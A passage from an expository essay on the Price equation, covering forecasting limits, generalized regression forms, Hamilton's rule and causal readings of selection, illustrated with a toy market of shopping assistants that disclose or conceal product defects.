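| 2 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 5.96 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 86.7 | 1.87 |

The three agree after one period because the first change depends only on the mean and the variance. After twenty periods, one is more than forty times another. The difference comes from types with very high fitness, which were too rare at the start to affect the mean but had multiplied enormously by the end. A sample used to estimate the starting distribution would probably have missed them, so the solution, though exact, is hard to apply in practice.

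Karev's method also covers frequency dependence, by letting fitness depend on population averages and totals. Someone still has to supply the fitness rule, such as 0.8 + 10(0.5 − p). The method also excludes new types, because a type absent at the start stays absent. For example, it could not forecast the effect of an assistant that a new company builds from scratch.

### Forecasting with luck

Even an analyst who knows the process can seldom say exactly how many successors each member will leave. Rice shows that putting expected numbers into the Price equation in place of actual ones can give the wrong answer, because the change in a type's share depends on its number of successors relative to the mean, and the mean is also uncertain.

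Rice's simplest example has two kinds of individual, with trait values 0 and 1. Those with value 0 leave either no descendants or one, and those with value 1 leave either one or two, with equal probability in each case. In a very large population split evenly between them, chance differences average out and the mean trait rises by 1/4. In a population with one individual of each kind, the four equally likely outcomes change the mean by 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1/6. The average change is 7/24, which is more than 1/4. Selection has a larger expected effect in the small population because a given difference in the number of descendants shifts the mean more when the total happens to be low.

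Luck can even reverse the expected direction of change. Rice compares individuals that always leave exactly one descendant with others that leave 1.04 on average but vary a great deal. Suppose the variable kind leaves two descendants with probability 0.52 and otherwise none, and there is again one individual of each kind. The steady one's share rises from 1/2 to 1 if the variable one leaves none, but falls only to 1/3 if it leaves two. On average, the steady kind's share rises by 0.15, even though its expected fitness is lower.

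This effect shrinks as the population grows if each individual's luck is independent, but it may not shrink if all individuals of one type have good and bad periods together. Assistants built on the same model might well do so, since one outage or scandal would affect them all.

To allow for luck, Rice derives a separate equation for the expected change. It adds a term that Price's equation lacks, for cases where an individual that has more offspring than expected also has different offspring. For example, a bird with an unusually large brood may raise smaller chicks because it has less food for each. Rice describes the Price equation as "exact only in hindsight", while the new equation is exact beforehand. But an analyst must know the probabilities of all the outcomes to use it, and must make the same closing assumptions as before to look more than one generation ahead.

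### An epidemic

Researchers who study disease evolution make forecasts by combining the Price equation with a second model. *Evolution of parasite transmission dispersion* describes one such framework, in which an epidemic model tracks the numbers of hosts, the Price equation tracks the parasite's average traits, and each affects the other.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that several strains of a parasite are circulating. Strain i spreads at the rate bᵢS, where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, and it loses infections at the rate vᵢ because it kills its hosts. If all other losses are the same for every strain, the strain's rate of growth is bᵢS − vᵢ minus a constant. Without mutation, the mean of v, the parasite's *virulence*, then changes at the rate

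S Cov(b, v) − Var(v)

Suppose also that the deadlier strains spread faster, so that Cov(b, v) is positive. Early in the epidemic, S is large and virulence may rise. As people catch the disease, S falls and selection begins to favor the less deadly strains. This reversal follows from a model of infection that researchers can check against other evidence, whereas the multiplier of 10 for the assistants was a guess added afterwards.

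The epidemic model supplies S at each moment but not the new variance and covariance, so the closure problem remains. *Treating symptomatic infections and the co-evolution of virulence and drug resistance* compares forecasts from the Price equation with a simulation of 20 strains with randomly drawn traits. The forecasts were right that virulence would fall faster in drug-sensitive infections than in drug-resistant ones. They were also right at first about the number of infections of each kind, but soon overestimated the drug-sensitive infections and underestimated the resistant ones. Eventually they predicted that the parasites would become completely harmless. One would expect such errors if a forecast keeps using the starting variances while selection removes strains and leaves the rest more alike.

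Coupling can also work in both directions between species. *Host–parasite coevolution* uses one Price equation for the hosts and another for the parasites, so that selection in one species changes the environment of the other. It also reports an earlier result that selection raises a population's mean fitness, but the population then becomes more crowded, which lowers mean fitness by almost exactly the same amount. A forecast based on the selection term alone would wrongly predict that mean fitness keeps rising.

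### Does the fault lie in the equation?

Frank considers dynamic insufficiency a misdirected complaint about the Price equation. In his view, sufficiency is a property of the assumptions and information brought to a problem, and an equation that only rearranges quantities can neither have it nor lack it. The standard models of population genetics can make forecasts because they assume particular fitnesses and a particular pattern of mating. Adding the same assumptions to the Price equation gives the same forecasts. Van Veelen and his colleagues agree, writing in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* that a model can be dynamically sufficient or insufficient but an identity cannot.

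Frank also distinguishes two ways to use the equation. Working forwards, one assumes the fitnesses and the changes in transmission and deduces the next population. Working backwards, one starts with two observed populations and a record of descent, and calculates what the fitnesses and changes must have been. The first quarter's figures of 0.8 and 1.2 came from working backwards, and the forecast of 0.392 came from working forwards with the same figures, on the assumption that they will last. The notation is the same in both directions, so it is easy to switch without noticing.

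Frank is right that the Price equation is no worse off than a rival that makes the same assumptions, but his reply doesn't fully resolve the problem with higher moments. The derivation uses the rule q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄, which gives each type's new share. With fixed fitnesses and faithful copying, a modeller can apply that rule repeatedly, because it keeps track of every type. The problem arises only when the modeller averages over the types to get a mean and a covariance, and discards the individual shares. A modeller who wants to forecast would usually do better to keep them.

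The complaint therefore survives only as a warning against treating the equation's terms as constants. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, a recent paper in the dispute over social evolution, proposes a useful test: the terms of a meaningful rule should separate a model's fixed parameters from the current state of the population. With fixed fitnesses, the regression form passes this test for the assistants, because the slope stays at −0.4 while the variance changes with p. Under frequency dependence it fails, because the slope changes from −0.4 to +0.2 in a single quarter. The fixed parameters are then −0.4 and 10, and the 10 had no effect on the first quarter's figures.

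Dynamic sufficiency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Both forecasts for the second quarter meet this standard, since each can be run forward indefinitely, but at most one is right. To choose between them, an analyst would need records from a quarter that began with a different share of disclosing assistants, or evidence about why customers pick particular assistants.

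## Do its terms mean anything when effects are not linear?

The first quarter's slope of −0.4 was easy to interpret because there were only two kinds of assistant, so the slope was the difference in fitness between them. With three or more trait values, a straight line may fit badly. The regression form still holds exactly, but it is less clear what its slope measures.

According to *The problem with the price equation*, overlooking this has damaged the study of social evolution. Statisticians who fit a regression also check whether the model suits the data and whether they have enough data to tell. Van Veelen complains that users of the Price equation adopted the regression coefficients without these checks.

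### Two exact equations for one quarter

Suppose that 25 assistants disclose none of the defects they know of, 50 disclose half and 25 disclose all. Customers like some candour but tire of long lists of warnings, so the three groups leave 15, 65 and 20 successors, or fitnesses of 0.6, 1.3 and 0.8 successors per assistant. Nobody retrains the successors, so they disclose the same share of defects as their predecessors. The mean share disclosed rises from 0.50 to 0.525.

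The least-squares line through these fitnesses has a slope of 0.2, and the variance of z is 0.125. The selection term is therefore 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025, which is exactly the change in the mean. But the line gives fitnesses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for the three groups. Each value is off by 0.3, and the highest is for full disclosure, although half disclosure did best.

The curve w = 0.6 + 2.6z − 2.4z² passes through all three points. It gives a different equation for the selection term:

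2.6 Var(z) − 2.4 Cov(z, z²) = 0.325 − 0.300 = 0.025

This is exact too, although the coefficient on z is now 2.6 instead of 0.2.

van Veelen shows why both work. Take any model of fitness that includes a constant and a term in z, fit it by least squares, and call the fitted values ŵ. Least squares chooses the constant so that the errors, w − ŵ, add up to zero. It chooses the coefficient on z so that the errors multiplied by z also add up to zero. The sums of ŵ and zŵ over the population therefore equal the sums of w and zw. Since the covariance depends on fitness only through those two sums, Cov(ŵ, z) = Cov(w, z), however badly the model fits. If the model is a polynomial with coefficients β₁ to β_R, it follows that

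w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(z, z²) + … + β_R Cov(z, z^R) + E(wΔz)

This is the *Generalized Price equation* in regression form. Setting R = 1 gives Price's own regression form. Each choice of R gives a different identity, and a coefficient that appears in several of them usually has a different value in each.

So exactness is no reason to prefer the straight-line version. To illustrate this, van Veelen divides the covariance by Planck's constant times the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest, then multiplies by the same quantity. The result is still an identity, but its new coefficient is meaningless. Choosing sensibly among the exact equations requires finding out how fitness depends on the trait.

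### A simulation with a known answer

In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen applies two of these equations to artificial data. The parent population has 2,500 members at each of eleven values of the trait z, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Offspring are identical to their parents, so the transmission term is zero. A parent's expected number of offspring is 1 + z in one data set and 1 + z² in the other, with random variation around both. The table shows the fitted coefficients, with the true values in brackets.

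| Expected offspring | Equation fitted | Coefficient on z | Coefficient on z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + z | Linear | 0.982 (1) | Not included (0) |
| 1 + z | Quadratic | 0.998 (1) | −0.016 (0) |
| 1 + z² | Quadratic | 0.040 (0) | 0.944 (1) |
| 1 + z² | Linear | 0.984 (0) | Not included (1) |

Including an unnecessary term did little harm, because its coefficient came out close to zero. Omitting a necessary term did more harm, because the linear equation then gave a slope of 0.984 for data whose true linear coefficient was 0, even though it was still an identity.

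The two linear fits also have almost the same slope, so the slopes alone do not distinguish a trait that matters equally at every level from one that hardly matters until it is well developed. This near match depends on the parents' trait values. When those values are spread evenly around a midpoint m, the best line through z² has a slope of 2m, which is 1 in the simulation. The expected slope would have been 0.5 if the values had ranged only from 0 to 0.5, and 1.5 if they had ranged only from 0.5 to 1.

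Even the right model needs enough data. van Veelen gives the example of a population of two, in which the individual with a certain gene has two offspring and the other has none. The slope is 2, but luck could easily explain it. Counting the whole population does not remove this uncertainty. Suppose a doctor wants to know a newborn's chances of surviving a disorder that affects one person in a million. Records of everyone born with it in Britain over several years may cover only a handful of people, too few for a confident answer. Likewise, an analyst could count every shopping assistant on the market and still not know how disclosure affects sales.

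### Coefficients that shift

A model is *misspecified* if it has the wrong form or leaves out something relevant. According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, one symptom is that the model's coefficients change with the make-up of the parent population, even when the process that determines fitness stays the same.

If the fitnesses of the three groups of assistants stay at 0.6, 1.3 and 0.8, mean disclosure rises from 0.525 to 0.532 in the second quarter, falls to 0.529 in the third, and then drifts back towards 0.50 as the assistants that disclose half replace the others. The slope falls from 0.2 to 0.09 and then to −0.06. A forecaster who assumed it would stay at 0.2 would expect disclosure to rise until every assistant disclosed everything. The coefficients of the quadratic equation stay at 2.6 and −2.4 throughout.

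Biologists often call such shifts dynamic insufficiency. Van Veelen considers that label a mistake, and his example of a gene variant that is most useful in a single copy supports him. Let z be 0, ½ or 1 for zero, one or two copies, and let fitness be a constant plus z − z². With random mating, the variant's current frequency is enough to calculate its frequency in every later generation, so the model is dynamically sufficient. Yet the slope in the linear equation is ½ − z̄, where z̄ is the variant's frequency, so it is positive while the variant is rare and negative once its frequency passes one half. The slope shifts because the equation fits a straight line to a curved relationship between z and fitness.

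Van Veelen's complaint about prediction is sound. A line fitted to one generation gives a single number for the slope, and nothing in the fit shows that this number will change. The linear equation would give perfect forecasts if we knew that the slope was ½ − z̄, but that formula comes from the quadratic model.

The Generalized Price equation does not remove the difficulty, however. A quadratic can pass through any three points, so its perfect fit to the three groups is no evidence about an assistant that discloses 75% of defects. The curve gives that assistant a fitness of 1.2, but this is a guess. Adding powers of z will not reveal frequency dependence either, because an analyst would see it only when the coefficients changed in a later quarter.

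### What selection responds to

Gardner rejects the idea that the Price equation assumes linearity. He says it shows that natural selection "only *cares* about additive effects", meaning the part of fitness that a straight-line fit to the trait captures.

This is right over a single step, as van Veelen's own derivation proves, because the errors cannot affect the covariance. If the assistants had really had the fitnesses on the line, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the groups would have ended the quarter in the proportions 22.5, 50 and 27.5. They actually ended at 15, 65 and 20. Both populations have a mean of 0.525, but the first has a variance of 0.124 and the second 0.087, so they will respond differently to selection in the next quarter. Only the linear part of fitness affects the change in the mean, but the rest helps determine the variation left for later selection. Gardner's reply therefore works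 for description, which is what he wants the equation for, but does not help with forecasting.

In 2011 Gardner and two colleagues went further and compared nature to a statistician who analyses the effects of genes by least squares. Van Veelen objects to the comparison in a reply published with *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. Statisticians use least squares to estimate unknown relationships because, under certain conditions, it is the most precise of the unbiased linear methods. In a theoretical model the relationship is already known, because the modeller wrote it down, so replacing a nonlinear relationship with a straight line only introduces error.

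The biologist François Rousset argued in 2015 that such a line is not misspecified, because its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the variables in the regression. Van Veelen answers that least squares gives every model errors with these properties, so no model could fail this test. The line through the three groups of assistants passes the test, even though its errors of −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3 plainly follow a curve.

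### Hamilton's rule

The argument over slopes matters to biologists largely because of *Hamilton's rule*, which states that altruism spreads if rb > c. Here c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is the genetic relatedness between them. In 2010, Martin Nowak and two colleagues wrote that the rule "almost never holds". The next year, more than a hundred biologists replied that inclusive fitness, the idea behind the rule, is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

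The rule follows from the Price equation if the effects are linear. Let z be 1 for an altruist and 0 otherwise, let y be the same number for its partner, and let fitness be a constant − cz + by. Then Cov(w, z) = −c Var(z) + b Cov(z, y). Relatedness, r, is Cov(z, y)/Var(z), which measures how much likelier altruists are than others to have an altruist as a partner. With faithful transmission,

w̄Δz̄ = (rb − c) Var(z)

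Now suppose that two altruists who meet each gain an extra benefit, d. This adds dzy to fitness, and *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* gives the condition for altruism to spread as

rb + [r + (1 − r)z̄]d > c

David Queller proposed a rule of this kind in 1985. When b, c and d are all 1 and r is ¼, altruism spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population are already altruists.

One can still use rb > c in this case by fitting a regression with terms for z and y but not for their product. The table shows the cost and benefit from this regression.

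| Share of altruists | Fitted cost, c | Fitted benefit, b | rb | Altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.68 | 1.32 | 0.33 | Declines |
| 67% | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.40 | Holds steady |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.68 | 0.42 | Spreads |

The rule gives the correct direction in every row. But the fitted cost more than halves between the first row and the last, even though altruism has the same effects within any given pair. The cost to an altruist is 1 if its partner is selfish and 0 if its partner is also an altruist, because the extra benefit then offsets the cost. The fitted cost is a weighted average of these two values, and the weights depend on how common altruists are.

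van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, calls this reverse engineering the costs and benefits so that the rule holds. If b and c have to be fixed quantities with a meaning of their own, the rule can get the direction wrong. An example is a group in which one member's cooperation makes a difference only if enough others cooperate. So the claims that the rule always holds and that it almost never does rest partly on different definitions of cost and benefit.

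Van Veelen's best argument for the longer rule is an analogy with a rule even simpler than the classical one. This rule comes from regressing fitness on an individual's own trait, with no term for its partner, and says that the trait spreads if the slope is positive. It also always gets the direction of selection on altruism right. Biologists don't use it, because it would hide the fact that altruism is costly and spreads only through benefits to relatives. By the same reasoning, they should not hide the extra benefit of mutual altruism inside b and c. Defenders of the classical rule cannot reply that it is exact, since the simpler rule is equally exact.

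### Kin selection and group selection

Biologists have explained altruism by *kin selection*, in which it spreads because it helps relatives, and by *group selection*, in which it spreads because groups of altruists do better than other groups. Gardner regards these as two descriptions of one process and considers the long debate between their supporters "largely over nothing". Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* likewise presents the equation as the basis of both theories.

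van Veelen denies that they are equivalent, and separates kin selection, which is a process, from Hamilton's rule, which is a formula that may or may not describe it. If altruists end up together for some reason other than common descent, there can be group selection without kin selection, and the rule still works as long as the effects are linear. If relatives interact and the effects are not linear, there is kin selection, but the rule with fixed costs and benefits can fail.

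An intermediate position is that the two approaches are equally general because they have the same limitations. Queller argued for this in 1992, and *Queller's 'Separation Condition' Explained and Defended* (Birch and Marshall, 2014) defends him against van Veelen and his colleagues. This claim is more modest than Gardner's, since two methods can share limitations without describing the same process.

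Gardner has the better case when the aim is to describe the total change, because both approaches divide up the same covariance. But this does not show that their parts are equally useful for prediction. A forecaster needs to know which parts will stay constant as the population changes, and that depends on how individuals affect one another and how they come to interact.

### The reviewers' objections

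*eLife* published the reviews of *The general version of Hamilton's rule* with van Veelen's replies. One reviewer agreed with most of the paper but objected to the word "generalized", because putting fitted fitnesses into the covariance form does not extend it to any new case. Van Veelen accepted this but kept the name because he had no better one, and he noted that the regression form does become more general.

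The same reviewer pointed out that many users of the Price equation say they are only describing a population. On this view, they need to justify a model only when they make predictions or causal claims. Van Veelen replied that descriptive statistics are only a preliminary to empirical work, and that his main target is theorists who know the correct model and use a straight line anyway. The reviewer is right about description, because the slope correctly summarises one step whatever the true relationship is. But that defence does not justify using the slope in forecasts, where van Veelen's criticism matters most.

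The reviewer also doubted that real populations have a "true" model to find. Van Veelen answered that classical statistics always assumes that some process generated the data, and that any doubt about the model is also a doubt about the matching version of the Price equation. This is reasonable, but it means researchers with little data may have no good grounds for choosing any version.

Another reviewer objected on practical grounds that the longer rules have more coefficients to estimate, while biologists seldom estimate even r, b and c. They usually test whether altruism is more common among closer relatives. Van Veelen accepted that his results may not much affect such comparisons. But he said that all twelve explicit tests of Hamilton's rule in a 2014 review by Andrew Bourke were misguided, because the rule cannot fail if regression defines its costs and benefits. He wants researchers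 to ask which version of the rule applies to which behaviour.

A third reviewer rejected the paper, saying it treated an exact result as a linear approximation. But Van Veelen had written repeatedly that the classical rule is exact, and the reviewer who had objected to the name agreed with him on this. The editors raised their assessment from "valuable" for the first version to "landmark" for the final one.

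The third reviewer also said that others had already done similar work, citing a 2010 study that fitted a polynomial version of Hamilton's rule to data on cooperating bacteria. In his reply, van Veelen points out that most of the curvature in those data came from measuring fitness as the factor by which the bacteria multiplied. A population that grows at a constant rate m multiplies by e^(mt) over a time t, so a linear effect on the growth rate becomes a curved effect on that factor. When fitness was measured as a growth rate, the lines for the cooperating bacteria and the cheats were nearly straight but not parallel, so the classical rule was still too simple.

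The same would apply to shopping assistants. If their monthly growth rate changed linearly with disclosure, the number of successors after a quarter, which the Price equation uses, would still follow a curve. With enough data, an analyst could find the right curve, but it would not show whether customers were responding to disclosure or to something that accompanies it, such as a higher price.

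## When can the selection term be read as a cause?

A company that sees assistants that conceal defects becoming more common may want to know whether its own assistant would grow faster if it stopped disclosing them. The selection term of −0.10 shows only that disclosure was associated with fewer successors, so the company cannot use it to answer this question.

### Selection of and selection for

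The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a pair of terms for this difference in 1984. According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is *selection of* a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, and *selection for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Sober illustrates the difference with a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are another colour, only red marbles get through. There is selection for roundness, and there is selection of redness only because the round marbles happen to be red.

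Something similar could happen with disclosure. Suppose that half of 200 assistants disclose defects and that customers care only about speed. A fast assistant leaves 1.4 successors and a slow one leaves 0.6, whether or not it discloses. But only 25% of the disclosing assistants are fast, compared with 75% of the concealing ones, perhaps because the companies that invest most in speed happen to train their assistants to conceal defects.

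| | Fast | Slow | Successors | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing assistants | 25 | 75 | 35 + 45 = 80 | 0.8 |
| Concealing assistants | 75 | 25 | 105 + 15 = 120 | 1.2 |

The average fitnesses are the same as in the original example, so the selection term is again −0.10. But a company that made its assistant disclose defects and changed nothing else would neither gain nor lose customers. There is selection for speed, because speed causes the differences in fitness, and there is selection of concealment only because it is correlated with speed.

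The two cases also diverge over time. Without retraining, the share of assistants that disclose falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in the first three months in both cases. If disclosure itself reduces growth, the share is 0.04 after two years and keeps falling towards zero. If speed is the cause, the share levels off at 0.25, because the slow assistants disappear and a quarter of the fast ones disclose.

Gardner defines selection as the covariance between trait and fitness, so by his definition there is selection against disclosure in both cases. This is what Sober calls "selection of", and it is a legitimate use of the word. But it would be a mistake to conclude from selection in this sense that disclosure makes a company lose customers.

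The table is also consistent with disclosure causing slowness, since checking for defects takes time and could make most disclosing assistants slow. Disclosure would then reduce growth by reducing speed, and a company that made its assistant disclose should expect to lose customers. Comparing fast assistants only with fast ones and slow only with slow cannot settle which explanation is right. Disclosure makes no difference to growth within either group, but this shows that disclosure has no effect only if disclosure and speed merely occur together. If disclosure causes slowness, the comparison removes the effect that disclosure has through speed.

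### Finding the cause

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the theory of natural selection in a 2010 book. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, takes them to argue that there cannot be selection for only one of two traits that always occur together. For example, every heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, so the two traits have the same covariance with fitness. Sober replies that a biologist could muffle the noise, or stop the pumping and leave the noise, and see which change affected survival. Geneticists run this kind of test when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together. A company could do the same by switching disclosure on or off at random in copies of the same assistant.

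Without an experiment, the evidence can be much weaker. *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers data on the traits of a population's latest generation, with no record of who descended from whom. In its model, traits affect reproduction in every generation, and offspring inherit the unobserved factors behind each trait. All the traits that affect reproduction, directly or through other traits, then become statistically associated, but direct causal links among the traits could produce exactly the same associations. Dai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such data can show that a trait played no part in selection but can never show that it did. Comparing several environments or generations reveals more of the causal links but does not remove this limit.

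A survey finding that most assistants on the market were fast and concealed defects would not show that the market had selected for either trait. To apply the Price equation, an analyst must also know how many successors each assistant left. Those data can show whether assistants that concealed defects left more successors on average (selection of concealment). Showing that they did so because they concealed defects (selection for concealment) still requires an experiment or an assumption about what else affects growth.

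### Removing one process at a time

There is a further difficulty even for someone who only wants to know how much of the change came from selection of the trait, whatever its cause. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, approach it by asking what would have happened without selection, and what would have happened without changes in transmission. They write δ for the difference between a member and its successors, and divide the total change into three parts:

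Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + Cov(w/w̄, δ) + δ̄

For the original hundred assistants, mean fitness is 1, and δ is −0.05 in the disclosing lineage and +0.10 in the concealing one. Cov(w/w̄, z) is still −0.10, and δ̄ is +0.025. Cov(w/w̄, δ) is positive, at +0.015, because retraining increased disclosure in the lineage that grew.

Okasha and Otsuka would remove the retraining by setting δ to zero for every assistant and leaving the fitnesses unchanged. This eliminates Cov(w/w̄, δ) and δ̄, which sum to Price's transmission term of +0.04. They would remove selection by giving every assistant the same fitness and leaving the trait values and the retraining unchanged. This eliminates both covariances, which sum to −0.085. The table shows the share of assistants that would disclose defects at the end of the quarter in each case.

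| | No retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fitnesses | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| Actual fitnesses | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Selection made a difference of −0.085, from 0.525 to 0.44, and retraining made a difference of +0.04, from 0.40 to 0.44. These add up to −0.045 rather than the actual change of −0.06, because both include the same +0.015. That amount exists only because both processes were at work. Retraining raises disclosure in the concealing lineage and lowers it in the disclosing one, so it raises the average more when selection has enlarged the concealing lineage. The +0.015 counts as transmission in Price's order and as selection in the reverse order, so there is no single answer to how much of the decline is due to the market.

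The two contributions add up to the total if Cov(w/w̄, δ) is zero. The covariance is often close to zero for mutation, which usually has little to do with how many offspring an individual leaves. It is less likely to be zero for genes that get into more than their fair share of an animal's sperm or eggs, since these genes often make the animal less healthy. A zero covariance is also doubtful for shopping assistants, because companies are likely to retrain them in response to sales.

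That possibility is a bigger problem than a failure to add up. Equalising the fitnesses while leaving the retraining alone makes sense only if fitness does not affect retraining. If a company retrains its assistant because it is losing customers, removing the differences in growth would also remove some of the retraining, and −0.085 would no longer be the difference that selection made. So calculating even the contribution of selection of a trait requires a causal assumption. Okasha and Otsuka call this result striking and not widely appreciated.

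The answer also depends on the δ assigned to members that leave no successors. This value has no effect on the Price equation, but it does affect δ̄. Suppose that ten of the fifty disclosing assistants left no successors and the other forty left one each, while every concealing assistant left at least one. Price's convention sets δ to zero for the ten, which makes δ̄ +0.03 and selection's contribution −0.09. Giving them the δ they would have had with successors, presumably −0.05, restores δ̄ to +0.025 and selection's contribution to −0.085. Okasha and Otsuka prefer the second convention for causal questions, although nobody can observe the values it requires.

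### A causal graph for the breeder's equation

Okasha and Otsuka state such assumptions in a *causal graph*, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their basic graph is

w ← z → z′

where z′ is the average trait value of a member's successors. The member's trait affects its fitness and its successors' traits, but neither of these affects the other. Each variable also has further causes, which they write as ε_w, ε_z and ε_z′, and a dashed line allows ε_w and ε_z′ to be connected.

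The breeder's equation follows from this graph. Since z′ = z + δ, one can combine the two covariances in the three-part split:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z′) + δ̄

In the graph, w and z′ can be associated through z or through their other causes. A rule that the geneticist Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s gives the association through z as the slope of relative fitness on z, times the slope of z′ on z, times Var(z). The slope of relative fitness times the variance is Cov(w/w̄, z), and the slope of z′ on z is Cov(z, z′)/Var(z). Therefore

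Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) × Cov(z, z′)/Var(z) + Cov(ε_w, ε_z′) + δ̄

The fraction is the trait's heritability. If the last two terms are zero, the change in the mean is the selection term times the heritability, which is the breeder's equation.

For the assistants, the slope of z′ on z is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Multiplying this by the selection term gives −0.10 × 0.85 = −0.085, and adding δ̄ gives the actual change of −0.06. The breeder's equation would have predicted −0.085, because it assumes that retraining does not change the average. The heritability also explains why the contributions of selection and retraining did not add up. When the other causes are unconnected, Cov(w/w̄, δ) equals the selection term times the heritability minus one, here −0.10 × −0.15 = +0.015. This covariance is zero only if heritability is perfect or the trait is not selected.

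Under this graph, one could in principle change each factor separately. Giving all the assistants the same fitness would eliminate the selection term but leave the heritability and δ̄ unchanged. Adjusting all the retraining by the same amount could bring δ̄ to zero without affecting the other two. If the companies retrained every successor to disclose 52.5% of the time, whatever its predecessor did, the heritability would be zero but δ̄ would still be +0.025. These are distinct causal factors, but the −0.085 can't be split into a part due to selection and a part due to heritability, because the two are multiplied together.

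The breeder's equation can be wrong about a population even if the graph is right, because in any finite population the other causes will be slightly correlated by chance. The equation can make forecasts because it assumes that the arrows and the strengths of their effects will stay the same while the population changes. The accuracy of those forecasts is an empirical question.

### When one trait does two things

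Okasha and Otsuka then describe a gene for which this graph is wrong. The gene raises fertility, but it also leads its carriers to move to a place with high radiation. The radiation makes them less likely to survive and causes mutations in the genes they pass on. Biologists call multiple effects of one gene *pleiotropy*. If u stands for the move, the graph also needs the arrows z → u, u → w and u → z′, because the gene causes the move and the move affects both fitness and transmission.

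Complaints from manufacturers could play the same role for shopping assistants. An assistant that discloses defects attracts complaints, which reduce its business and also lead its company to retrain it. If manufacturers agreed to stop complaining, the selection term, the heritability and the average effect of retraining would all change at once. One could still calculate all three from the records, but they would not measure separate mechanisms.

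Okasha and Otsuka conclude that no causal reading of the Price equation is correct for every population. This is well supported, because the records of w, z and z′ could be identical under both graphs. The conclusion does not depend on their particular way of removing selection.

### Fast deer and generous groups

Price and Hamilton used the equation to study selection among groups. If a population consists of groups of equal size, and W and Z are the average fitness and trait value of a group, the selection term splits into two parts:

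Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + the average of Cov(w, z) within groups

For an altruistic trait, the between-group part is positive, because groups with more altruists do better, and the within-group part is negative, because altruists do worse than non-altruists in their own group. The trait spreads if the between-group part is larger. Hamilton thought this gave a "formal separation of levels of selection".

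Okasha and Otsuka object that the between-group part can be nonzero even when groups have no effect on anyone's fitness. They use the biologist George Williams's distinction between a group benefit that explains why a trait evolved and one that is only a by-product. Herds with many fast deer do well, but speed evolved because it helps each deer escape predators, so the herd's success is a by-product.

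The by-product can be large. Suppose two companies each have fifty shopping assistants, and 80% of the assistants at the first company and 20% at the second disclose defects. Customers respond only to the individual assistant, so fitness is 0.8 for every disclosing assistant and 1.2 for every concealing one. The companies' average fitnesses are then 0.88 and 1.12. The between-company part is −0.036 and the within-company part is −0.064, for a total of −0.10. More than a third of the selection term therefore appears as selection between companies, although customers ignored the company. If customers instead chose by company alone, so that every assistant had a fitness of 0.88 at the first company and 1.12 at the second, the between-company part would still be −0.036.

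In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) simulate consumers who harvest a renewable resource and can copy one another's habits, and split selection into individual and group components. When each neighbourhood has its own resource, they find that group selection for restraint overcomes individual selection against it. The simulation's rules support reading the group component as a cause, since a consumer who takes less leaves more for the neighbours. When everyone draws on one global resource, they report that both components favour unrestrained harvesting. Calling this group selection is more doubtful, because a group's restraint leaves no more for its own members than for anyone else. Groups of heavy harvesters may do better mainly because each heavy harvester does, as in the herd of fast deer.

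### Hidden common causes

In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) argues that Okasha and Otsuka's account leads one to apply the equation to causal structures in which hidden common causes make the effects impossible to estimate, and that they ignore this problem for the sake of simplicity. He also considers their counterfactual account poorly justified, and argues that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better causal account.

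The objection about hidden causes concerns the dashed line in Okasha and Otsuka's graph. They include Cov(ε_w, ε_z′) in their derivation but then assume that it is zero. Suppose, for example, that half the assistants in each lineage belong to well-funded companies. Their fitness is 0.2 above their lineage's average, and better retraining puts their successors' rate of disclosure 5 percentage points above the lineage's average. The other half are below both averages by the same amounts. Cov(ε_w, ε_z′) is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the share that disclose falls by 0.05 instead of 0.06, a difference due to funding rather than disclosure.

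An analyst with complete records could at least calculate this 0.01. A hidden cause that also affects the trait, as company strategy did in the example with fast and slow assistants, is worse because it makes the slope of fitness on the trait misleading. Glymour is right that this problem shouldn't be assumed away for convenience. His criticism is a reason not to use their basic graph, but it doesn't undermine their main conclusion that a causal reading requires a causal model, which matters more if hidden causes are common.

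Partial derivatives have an advantage over removing a whole process. A *partial derivative* measures how fast one quantity changes with another while everything else stays fixed. In the original example, raising δ by one percentage point in the concealing lineage raises the final share by 0.6 of a point, since that lineage supplies 60 of the 100 successors. Doing the same in the disclosing lineage raises it by 0.4 of a point. A regulator can use these figures to see where retraining would do more good, without having to imagine a market with no selection or divide up the +0.015.

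But derivatives do not remove the need for a graph, because someone must still decide what to hold fixed. If disclosure slows assistants down, its effect on fitness is zero if speed is held fixed and −0.4 if speed can respond. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* describes a similar problem in a widely used method for studying selection among relatives. The method takes a derivative as if an individual's trait caused its relative's trait, when in general the two only vary together. The result is still correct, but a reader who took the derivative literally would infer an effect that does not exist.

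### The wage gap

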